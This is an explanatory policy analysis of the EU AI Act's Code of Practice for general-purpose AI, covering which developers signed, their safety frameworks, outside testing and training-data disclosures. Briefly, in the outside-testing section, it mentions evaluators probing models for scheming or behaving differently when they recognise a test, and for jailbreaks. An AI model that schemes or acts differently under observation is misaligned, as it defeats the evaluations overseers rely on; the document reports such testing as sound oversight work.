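The AI Act applies whether or not a company signs, so the only added burden of signing is the difference between following the Code and proving compliance another way. When the European Commission invited providers to sign in July 2025, it promised them greater predictability and less administrative work. A company that refuses has to justify its own measures for each model, so a developer that releases several models a year would repeat that work often.

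Signing was also easy to reverse. A company could sign in July 2025, watch the regulator for a year, and withdraw before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Withdrawing would have attracted attention, as would refusing at the start.

However, signatories accept commitments that are more specific than the law, which leaves them less room to argue, for example, that testing by their own staff was enough. Signing is still worthwhile for a company that would have done most of what the code requires anyway.

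It is harder to judge how much the threat of fines mattered. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code's drafts, doubted that fines would deter companies whose expenses far exceed their revenues. OpenAI and Anthropic fitted that description in 2025, but Google did not. Its parent company is highly profitable, and a fine of 3% of its turnover would be very large. Papadatos still thought companies had a strong incentive to sign, partly because he believed the Code gave signatories a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Code does not provide that presumption, so the legal benefit of signing was smaller than he suggested.

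### What the companies already did

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared the Code's measures with the companies' safety policies in November 2025. The table draws on two of its comparisons, *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The Anthropic and OpenAI policies predate the Code. Google's dates from 22 September 2025, almost two months after the company agreed to sign, so the Google column may already reflect the Code. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

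| What the Code asks for | Anthropic (May 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess CBRN risks, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation | CBRN weapons and AI that does AI research; cyber under evaluation; manipulation left out | Biological and chemical risks, cyber and AI self-improvement; nuclear risks and autonomy still under research; no manipulation category | CBRN, cyber, manipulation and AI research; misalignment on an exploratory basis |
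| Model how a harm could come about | Yes, but no full risk models in the policy | Yes, but no full risk models in the policy | Yes, but no full risk models in the policy |
| Assign decisions and oversight | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide; board and an independent trust oversee | Leadership decides on advice from an internal group; a board committee can reverse the decision | Internal councils approve response plans, under the February 2025 version |
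| Have someone check the risk management itself | Audits of the security programme | Outside security audits for highly capable models | Auditing only as an example of a safeguard |
| Let staff raise concerns safely | Anonymous reporting, no retaliation | Company tracks and investigates reports | Nothing in the framework |
| Report to the AI Office | Would tell US authorities if a model needed stronger protection | No written duty to notify anyone outside | Would share information with governments once a model reached a critical level |

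All three companies already defined dangerous capabilities in advance, tested models for them and decided what protections a model needed before release. As a signatory, each could reuse most of this work in its Safety and Security Framework.

Harmful manipulation was the clearest addition for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had considered the risk but decided that it was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. The Code requires signatories to include it. The Code also requires Anthropic to manage the risk of cyber offence, which the company had still been studying. According to AI Frontiers, no company's framework comprehensively covered all four mandatory risks when the Code came out.

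Risk estimation was also new. The companies' policies mostly relied on capability thresholds, requiring certain protections if, for example, a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Papadatos pointed out that such thresholds do not show how likely an attack is. Under the Code, signatories commit to estimating both the probability and the severity of the harm, though they may do so in words instead of numbers. A company could therefore satisfy this measure with a rough judgement such as "unlikely but very severe", which would add little to what it already knew.

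The Code requires a signatory to name the kinds of attackers its security protections should withstand. Anthropic's policy already did this for its more dangerous models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). OpenAI's policy gave only illustrative examples of security controls. Google aligned its security goals with published levels from the research organisation RAND but did not commit to specific measures, because it expected the right ones to change.

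Having to give a regulator detailed evidence was perhaps the new duty with the largest practical effect. Companies had previously chosen what to disclose in their system cards and when. The code sets the contents and deadline of a Model Report, and the AI Office can compare it with competitors' reports. The code also limits companies' discretion by setting fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

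### Outside testing before and after signing

External evaluation had been one of the main disputes during drafting, but all three companies already used outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the companies' use of outside testing for three models from around the time of signing.

OpenAI had the widest external testing programme. For GPT-5, it listed nine outside groups, including the US and UK government AI institutes and METR, a nonprofit that tests whether models can act autonomously. At least one tester received a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals can otherwise hide what a model is able to do. But no group had continuous access for more than three weeks, and OpenAI made the final decision on which findings appeared in its system card.

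The institute recorded tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models. Both looked for misalignment, such as a model scheming or behaving differently when it recognises a test. Google did not name the outside groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gave them between three and five weeks with the model and switched off its safety filters. It let the groups choose their methods, then had its own experts rate the severity of what they found and write the reports.

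The Code sets a higher standard than this in some respects. Its examples of adequate access include a model's internal activations and its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before an answer), but Google's testers could only send requests and read the answers. The Code also bars a company from withholding an evaluator's findings indefinitely, whereas OpenAI required prior approval for publications based on confidential pre-release testing. A developer that releases frequent, modest upgrades could still avoid much of this testing through the exception for models at least as safe as an earlier one.

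### Other reasons to sign

Companies can sell their models in the EU without signing the code, so market access alone cannot explain the signatures. A more plausible motive, at least for OpenAI, is good relations with European governments, since it used its announcement to propose partnerships with them. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta, however, refused and kept selling in the EU.

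Reputation also mattered. OpenAI still advertises that it was the first US company to sign, and Anthropic presents itself as a supporter of transparency rules. Google signed after its main competitors had committed, noted that it was joining them, and devoted much of its short announcement to its concerns. Being the only one of the three to refuse would have been awkward for Google, but the practical advantages of signing probably mattered more.

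Signatories also gained regular access to the regulator through the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the Code. Most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI*. Members may comment on draft guidance and hear what the AI Office expects of them. The Office must convene the group at least once a year, but the group has met more often. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

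Taskforce membership gives signatories an advantage over companies that refused, because guidance can make a vague measure demanding or easy. As safeguards, the AI Office publishes the list of members and has committed to registering the meetings, and the Taskforce does not replace public consultations. None of the three companies mentioned such a group when they announced their decisions. Anthropic and Google said they wanted to work with the AI Office on how it applied the Code, so they may have expected one.

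The companies' statements are public relations documents, so they do not show which motive weighed most. But only the cost argument explains why Google signed a text it continued to criticise. Google had to comply with the Act anyway, and the regulator had promised that the Code would be the easiest way to do so.

### New safety policies

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, revised its safety policy twice after Google agreed to sign. It dates the revisions 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. The second revision, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but less than severe. It also has a section on when the company will accept a risk, a step the Code requires. Some of the wording closely follows the Code, such as the phrase "capabilities, propensities, and affordances" to describe a model.

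When deciding whether to accept a risk, Google may take into account that other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, because releasing its own model would then add little danger. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every developer used it, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. The Code's own exemptions instead compare a new model with one already shown to be safe.

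Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic said the framework covers all four of the Code's mandatory risks, including manipulation, which its earlier policy had left out. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, and revised it in February 2026. With two documents, the company can change its voluntary promises without changing what it has told regulators.

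OpenAI also kept its existing Preparedness Framework separate from its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it released on 28 May, ten months after announcing that it would sign (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the fuller framework that the Code requires. It makes OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for following the Code and the subsidiary's board responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU. OpenAI will review the framework at least once a year and draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code.

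The document sets three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN risks and loss of control. In the middle cyber tier, a model can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In the top tier, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm in these three areas.

It does neither for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand, because harms such as influence operations depend on how people use a model. Microsoft had made a similar argument when it tried and failed to get manipulation removed from the mandatory list. OpenAI appears to fall short here unless the confidential version contains the measurable tiers that the Code requires.

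OpenAI's policy is also weaker than the Code on outside experts. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" their input, whereas the Code normally requires independent evaluation before release. OpenAI went well beyond this wording with GPT-5, but its policy does not make clear when it would consider outside testing necessary.

The Code was only one reason for these documents. Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote theirs to comply with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and Anthropic names only that law in its account, referring to the rest as "other regulatory requirements". The best evidence of a European effect is that both companies had left manipulation out of their own policies and added it after signing the Code, which required them to cover it.

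### What outsiders can check

OpenAI describes in its framework how it writes Model Reports and when it updates them. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before enforcement began, also lists the company's system cards, outside testers and customer guidance as part of its approach. Google publishes safety reports and model cards, and Anthropic publishes system cards and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Readers can learn a good deal from these publications, but they can't tell whether a company sent the AI Office a complete Model Report on time, because the full reports are confidential.

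The Commission has used at least one signature to press for information. In April 2026, it was in talks with Anthropic about the company's models, including cyber security models not yet available in the EU. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic's commitment to the Code included assessing risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). If Regnier was right, Anthropic's signature let the Commission ask about the models earlier than the Act alone would have allowed, because the Act covers only models placed on the EU market.

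Independent reviewers have mostly judged the companies' published policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) concluded that companies' practices fell short of emerging standards, including the Code. Its reviewers found a lack of independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for protective measures. That same month, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the policies of twelve developers. The median score was 18%, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every point would have scored only 54%. The low scores show how vague the commitments were, but the paper used its own criteria, so they do not measure compliance with the Code.

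The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' policies had become fuller by July 2026, as deadlines in the US and EU approached. It still described them as having "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Meta and xAI, which had not signed the whole Code, had expanded their policies along with the three signatories, so the approaching legal duties may have mattered more than the signature.

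*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared the public documentation of 39 models, 18 of them from signatories including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories' models averaged 27.6 for transparency, against 26.3 for the others. They scored higher on information about use and deployment (63.0% against 46.8%) but lower on training data (45.1% against 51.2%) and on computing and energy use (5.6% against 16.7%).

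Part of that gap probably comes from the larger share of open-weight models among the non-signatories, since a developer that releases a model's weights has to document more about it. The comparison is also weak evidence about compliance, because the Code lets signatories give documentation to the AI Office without publishing it. By mid-2026, however, the Code had not visibly led signatories to publish more about their training data.

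## Meta refuses and xAI signs one chapter

Meta confirmed on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, eight days after the Commission released it. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Kaplan argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures, which he did not specify, "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also sided with the European companies asking for more time to comply, and warned that over-reach would slow the release of frontier models in Europe and hurt businesses that wanted to build on them.

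The Commission replied that companies outside the Code would have to show by other means that they complied with the Act, and could expect more scrutiny. It did not address Kaplan's two claims. The best way to test them is to read the texts.

### Legal uncertainty

Parts of the Code are vague enough to support Kaplan's first claim. Under Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must allocate responsibility for risk within the company, give the people responsible enough resources, and promote a "healthy risk culture". It is hard to say what counts as a healthy culture. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of this commitment. It concentrates on the allocation of responsibilities, "because the need for clarification is greatest here",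 and includes a detailed checklist. A company deciding whether to sign in July 2025 had no such guidance, and no guarantee that following the Code would be enough to comply with the Act.

Refusing the Code doesn't make Meta's obligations clearer, because it still has to interpret phrases in the Act such as "without undue delay" on its own. It may have to interpret the Code's vague passages too. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, interprets these formal requests to mean that the Office expects a provider to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Legally, Meta has to comply only with the Act. But if Mätzler is right, the AI Office uses the three chapters as a checklist for every provider, including Meta.

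### The Code beside the Act

Kaplan's second claim is easier to test because each measure in the Code is meant to fulfil a duty in Article 53 or Article 55.

| | What the Act requires | What a signatory promises |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Evaluation by state-of-the-art methods; recital 114 allows internal or external testing as appropriate | Independent evaluators before release, with two exceptions |
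| Copyright opt-outs | A policy to identify and respect them, "including through state-of-the-art technologies" | To follow robots.txt and other standardised or widely used signals |
| Piracy websites | A policy to comply with EU copyright law | To exclude sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers |
| Organisation of the company | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | Four defined risk responsibilities, enough resources and a healthy risk culture |

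The claim is strongest on company organisation, because Articles 53 and 55 contain nothing about who should be responsible for risk, what resources those people should have or what attitude staff should take. It is also fairly strong on outside testing, because a company could argue that tests by its own staff satisfy Article 55, whereas the Code normally requires outside testers.

The claim is weaker on copyright. Article 53 already requires companies to look for opt-outs with up-to-date technology, so a company that checked only robots.txt might fall short of the Act as well as the Code. Article 53 does not mention piracy websites, but a company could hardly claim to have a serious copyright policy if it collected training data from a site that a court had found to be a persistent infringer.

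There are legal arguments on both sides. The law firm Freshfields said the first draft went beyond the Act, which supports Kaplan, although the drafters rewrote that text three times before he saw the final version. In its analysis of Commitment 8, the Commission relies partly on the purpose of the text and on *effet utile*, the principle that EU rules should be read so that they have practical effect. The same principle would support the Code's approach to Article 55, because a duty to mitigate systemic risk achieves little if nobody in the company is responsible for it. The Commission also considers proportionality, which limits how much the drafters can justify in this way.

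A code has to add detail to the Act to be useful, so Kaplan's phrase "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration, but he was right that signatories promise things the Act does not spell out. How much this matters depends on how the AI Office treats companies that refuse to sign. The additional measures bind only signatories if the Office accepts methods that really differ from the Code's. But if it checks every company against the three chapters, companies will largely have to follow the Code whether or not they sign, which would make Kaplan's complaint much more serious.

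### Why Meta and not the others

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that Meta refused. Kaplan's statement does not explain why Meta decided differently, so the following explanation is an inference from Meta's circumstances.

In 2025 Meta was best known in AI for its Llama models, whose weights anybody could download. A developer that publishes weights can't take back the copies people download, add protections to them later or see how people use them. Much of the Safety and Security chapter assumes that a developer can do these things after release. Meta therefore had more reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to think that the Code did not suit its business. But this can't fully explain Meta's refusal, because Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models and signed the Code.

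The Act's open-source exemption would not have helped Meta much either. It lifts only part of the paperwork, and it has two limits that mattered for Llama:

- **The licence must be free.** Meta's licence for Llama required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which makes it doubtful that the models qualified at all.
- **The model must not carry systemic risk.** Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. For such a model, publishing the weights removes none of the duties.

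Meta also had a worse relationship with European regulators than the other developers did. In April 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta's handling of personal data in the EU, was monitoring how the company trained AI on users' public posts, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training*. Meta may therefore have expected less goodwill for signing than OpenAI did, and may have preferred to fight EU regulation openly.

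Some evidence suggests that Meta is slow to join voluntary schemes in general. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June 2026 the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for a voluntary US review in which OpenAI, Google and others already took part. As the title suggests, an agreement seemed close, so this is not a second refusal.

### The Muse models under the Act

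Meta no longer publishes the weights of all its models. It released Muse Spark, the first of its current Muse series, as a closed model in April 2026. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) and the later *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) cover the company's decisions on the models that followed.

| Model | Are the weights public? | Can the open-source exemption apply? |
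|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | No | No |
| Muse Glimmer, a smaller model | Yes | Possibly, if the licence is free enough |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Planned, as of September 2026 | Only if it carries no systemic risk |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided, as of September 2026 | Only if Meta publishes the weights and the model carries no systemic risk |
| Muse Wonder | Meta had not said when it released the model in October 2026 | Only if Meta publishes the weights and the model carries no systemic risk |

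Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, the computation for training a model is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of text or other data it learns from). Glimmer would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a lot for a small model. However, Meta distilled Glimmer from a larger model, meaning it trained Glimmer to imitate that model. The Commission's guidelines also count the computation spent on generating synthetic training data, so Glimmer's total could be much higher than its size suggests.

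Constantin wrote that Meta's obligations under the Act for Muse Wonder would depend on whether it releases the model's weights. This is true only for models without systemic risk. Meta presents Muse Wonder as a match for ChatGPT and Claude, and a model that capable very probably carries systemic risk as the Act defines it.

### What Meta has published

Meta released a safety report on Muse Spark. PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report*, a short machine-written summary, describes an assessment under the company's own Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta found elevated chemical and biological risks, added safeguards and checked that they worked before releasing the model. The report also covers jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's restrictions) and whether the model detects that it is being tested. A signatory would cover these topics in its Model Report, but Meta decides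 what goes into its own document, and outsiders can't tell what else it has given the AI Office.

The second document is Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, which the Act itself requires. Meta's Irish subsidiary filed it as the provider and gave 8 April 2026 as the date the model entered the EU market. Meta reports using every kind of source named in the Commission's template, including licensed data, web data collected by its own crawlers, synthetic data, and user data from Facebook and Instagram.

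The form includes a question on whether the provider has signed a code with commitments on copyright opt-outs. Meta answered "No" and then had to describe how it respects opt-outs, the kind of proof by other means that the Commission had demanded. Meta wrote only that its policy is to provide information about its crawlers on a page for web developers, and that this page may change. It did not name any opt-out signal that it follows. Elsewhere in the form, it wrote that its crawlers are "designed to respect standard web protocols". A photographer could not learn from these answers whether Meta reads the opt-out in an image file.

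*Muse Spark* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, graded the document C for transparency and D+ for usefulness. For usefulness, the section on crawled data scored 24% and the section on synthetic data scored zero.

These are poor marks, but many signatories did no better. The grades below come from AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, as of early December 2026.

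| Provider and model | Signed the Code? | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Yes | C | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | Safety chapter only | C | C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | No | C | D+ |
| Tencent, Hy3 | No | C+ | C |
| MiniMax, M3 | No | C+ | C |
| ByteDance, Seed 2.0 Pro | No | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | No | D+ | D+ |

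The best grades went to small developers, including Pleias, which signed the Code, and the Swiss AI Initiative, which did not.

Meta was also quicker than some signatories to file a summary of its training data. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three signatories (OpenAI, Google and Mistral) for releasing new models without a proper summary. The following March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) still found no summary from any leading developer. By July, Meta had filed one for Muse Spark, while Anthropic and Mistral had not used the official template, according to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. Maynard, who collects the filings in a public dataset, attributed most of the gaps to the later deadline for models already on sale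 before August 2025. That deadline can't explain why Anthropic's Fable 5 lacks a summary, a gap Maynard also mentions, because Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

The Dublin tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none, all from companies that signed the Code. The list includes no models from Alibaba or Moonshot, so it may partly reflect which companies the researchers examined. Still, it doesn't support the idea that companies outside the Code neglect this duty more than signatories do.

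### The cost of refusing

If refusing to sign had made it hard for Meta to operate in the EU, the clearest sign would be products withheld or delayed there. The Muse agent, which carries out tasks such as booking a trip, looks at first like an example. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026 but did not announce it for the EU until 7 December (*Meet Muse*, 2026).

The British launch suggests a different cause. The UK is outside the EU and has no AI Act, yet Meta launched the agent there only two weeks before launching it in the EU, according to Faisal (2026) in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*. British users therefore waited about eleven weeks, compared with thirteen for users in the EU. Before the UK launch, the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, had talked to Meta about its duties to users, and Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting, according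 to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Privacy was also a concern in the EU, as Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Meta launches Muse in the EU*. A study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) had already linked data protection rules to later launches of language models. Data protection therefore explains the delay better than the Code does, although ordinary commercial planning might also account for it.

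Outsiders also cannot see whether Meta has faced the extra scrutiny that the Commission promised. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, Commissioner Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta was one of five companies that did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received one (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. This may have favoured signatories, which have regular contact through their Taskforce, but Meta could have had its own talks with the Office. Signatories have also faced scrutiny. By November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

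By refusing to sign, Meta lost benefits such as a seat on the Signatory Taskforce and a possible reduction in fines. Only Meta knows how much lawyers' time it takes to justify its own methods instead. The refusal has not visibly stopped it from selling its models in the EU.

### xAI signs the longest chapter

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a choice that no other developer on the Commission's list has made. It signed the Safety and Security chapter, by far the most demanding, and declined the other two. So the amount of work can't have been its main objection.

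xAI explained its decision in a post on X at the end of July 2025, saying that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions over-reach and other requirements harmful to innovation. Its actions since then are consistent with a reluctance to disclose training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training datasets, and that in November 2026 it asked a federal appeals court to block enforcement against it while the case continues. In the EU, xAI must publish an equivalent summary even though it declined two chapters of the code, because the Act itself requires one.

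The European Commission states that xAI must show compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". In practice, xAI needs its own technical documentation for the AI Office, information for companies that build on Grok, and evidence that it has a copyright policy. Only the copyright evidence is partly public.

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*, dated 8 July 2026, has only two short sentences on how the company respects opt-outs. xAI wrote that it respects opt-out signals and gave the example of X users who have opted out of having their posts used for training, but this does not help anyone whose work is on another website.

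The company, by then renamed SpacexAI, filed a fuller version on 12 August, ten days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) adds that the company follows instructions not to train on content from the web, and that it uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets "as a signal" when deciding which websites to exclude.

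Both additions resemble measures in the Copyright chapter, which xAI had refused to sign, but they are looser. xAI does not name robots.txt or any other protocol, and it only takes an American list into account, whereas signatories commit to excluding persistent infringers. The timing suggests that the start of enforcement encouraged xAI to write more, but it also released a new version of the model, Grok 4.6, on the same day and had to update the summary anyway.

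xAI's signature on the safety chapter has not guaranteed careful conduct either. In August 2025, weeks after committing to the chapter, the company published a safety policy and then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in violation of it. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, based this account on company documents. The policy was xAI's own and the Commission could not yet enforce anything, so the episode does not prove a breach of the Code. It does show why a signature tells the public little until somebody checks what the company does.

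### Other developers that have not signed

No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax are all missing, and none appears to have publicly explained why. They may object to giving a foreign regulator detailed reports on their models, or they may sell too little in Europe to care, but this is guesswork.

Some Chinese providers that did not sign the Code still published training summaries under the Act. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, in early August 2026. By early December, AIAL's tracker also included summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. None of these three large companies had signed any part of the Code, yet they published summaries within four months of the start of enforcement. This suggests that the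 threat of fines moved them, or at least that they wanted to stay on the European market.

The tracker had no summary from Alibaba or Moonshot. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard reported that he had searched in July for a summary covering Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and found nothing. He cautioned that a missing summary is a breach only if Moonshot placed the model on the EU market. The Commission counts a free download as placing a model on the market, so a developer that publishes its weights worldwide probably has duties in the EU, even without an office or paying customers there.

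Among Western companies, Apple, NVIDIA, Adobe, Midjourney and Thinking Machines have not signed either, though they have attracted far less attention than Meta. All of them except Apple have training summaries in the Dublin tracker. NVIDIA and Adobe received better grades than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a company can stay out of the Code without a public quarrel and still do comparatively well on training summaries.

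## The campaign to stop the clock

A company could avoid the Code by not signing it, but changing the AI Act's dates required a new law. Between April and October 2025, the US government, trade associations, chief executives and several European governments pressed the Commission for a delay. They called the delay "stopping the clock", after an earlier measure that postponed some of the EU's sustainability rules for companies.

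### What there was to delay

A pause could have meant postponing the duties on GPAI models, which were due to begin on 2 August 2025. It could also have meant keeping that date but postponing enforcement, so that the Commission could not fine providers until later than August 2026. A third possibility was postponing the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply in August 2026. The high-risk rules affect far more companies, because they can cover a bank that uses AI to screen job applicants even if it has never developed a model. Many people calling for a pause did not say which kind they wanted, and some used the word "enforcement" for all three.

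Their main argument was that the rules would start before companies had the tools to comply. For high-risk systems, those tools were harmonised standards, which the Commission had requested from the European standards bodies in 2023. By April 2025 they were running late. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that the standards "are not mandatory" and that companies could develop high-risk systems without them, though standards would make compliance much easier. The delay left companies to interpret the Act themselves, without a presumption of conformity, but they could still comply.

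For GPAI models, the missing tool was the Code, which was late.

| Date in 2025 | Who asked | Length of the pause | Duties on GPAI models | High-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | US government | Not reported | Included | Included |
| 6 June | Czechia | Two years | Included | Included |
| 6 June | Germany | Open to an extension | Not mentioned | Included |
| 11 June | Polish deputy minister | Until the compliance tools are ready | Only if the Code was late | Only if standards were late |
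| Late June | Swedish prime minister | Not specified | Not separated | Not separated |
| 26 June | CCIA Europe, a technology trade association | Until all missing elements are in place | Included | Included |
| 30 June | Start-up founders and investors | Until there is legal clarity | Included | Included |
| 3 July | European chief executives | Two years | Included | Included |
| 16 September | Mario Draghi | Until the drawbacks are better understood | Left out | Included |
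| 10 October | Danish minister | Not specified | Left out | Included |

### The American letter

US Vice President JD Vance attacked EU regulation as "excessive" in February 2025. The same month, Joel Kaplan of Meta told a Brussels audience that the US administration was ready to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure the administration understood "what we experience".

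In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) reported that the Mission opposed adopting the Code in its current form and called it excessively burdensome. *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a larger request, based on a detailed commentary from the US side. The US wanted the Commission to pause implementation of the AI Act or, failing that, to make the Code more flexible and less prescriptive, keep it closer to the Act, protect trade secrets better and clarify how the Code related to EU copyright law.

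Model providers had already made most of these complaints about the earlier drafts. This overlap and Kaplan's remark suggest that the letter drew on the companies' objections, though they do not show who drafted what. The letter's effect on the Code is also hard to trace because the chairs published no draft between March and July. Changes made in that time could have come from the US government, the companies, or other participants' comments.

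The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported that it would not back down on the Code. In late May a spokesperson said that the GPAI rules would start on 2 August as planned, according to Table.Media's *Commission on the AI Act* (2025). But the Commission was also preparing a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify several digital laws, and ruled out no options for it.

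### Governments take up the idea

Poland, which chaired the Council of the European Union's meetings in the first half of 2025, raised the idea of postponing a law's dates "if compliance tools like standards are not available". It did so in a Council note for ministers, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), and gave as examples the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products.

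Poland said this was one of the ideas it had heard repeatedly from stakeholders. In April it had held a round table with 13 business groups, including the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, BusinessEurope and DigitalEurope. The list of participants includes no consumer or digital rights group. Poland also took written contributions from other organisations, so the idea may not have come from that meeting alone, but the note is unusually good evidence that a request from industry reached the ministers' agenda.

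When the ministers met on 6 June, Jan Kavalírek, Czechia's deputy minister of industry and trade, proposed a two-year delay for every part of the Act not yet in place. He argued that private companies needed more time because the requirements were so large and complex, Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. German digital minister Karsten Wildberger was "very open" to reviewing an extension because the standards were late, Table.Media reported. Spain's minister, Oscar López, supported simplification but not deregulation. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said.

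Commissioner Virkkunen sided with neither camp. She wanted to keep open the option of delaying parts of the Act in case the standards and guidelines came too late. But she also complained that talk of a delay was already creating uncertainty and making companies less willing to take part in preparing for the rules.

The US Chamber of Commerce backed a delay that day. Helzer and Torres (2025) wrote for the Chamber that the AI Office was not fully operational, that the Code was late, and that the Act penalised the American developers whose models European businesses depend on. They also cited costs of €300,000 to €400,000 for a small company, but that estimate was for companies developing high-risk systems, so it does not support a delay for large American model developers.

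Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, told Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, that he opposed an unconditional pause. He wanted the dates for high-risk systems to depend on whether standards existed, and the dates for GPAI models to depend on whether the Code existed. He also recognised that an amendment in the Commission's omnibus would come too late to stop the GPAI duties, because the Commission planned to propose the package in the last quarter of 2025, months after those duties would start.

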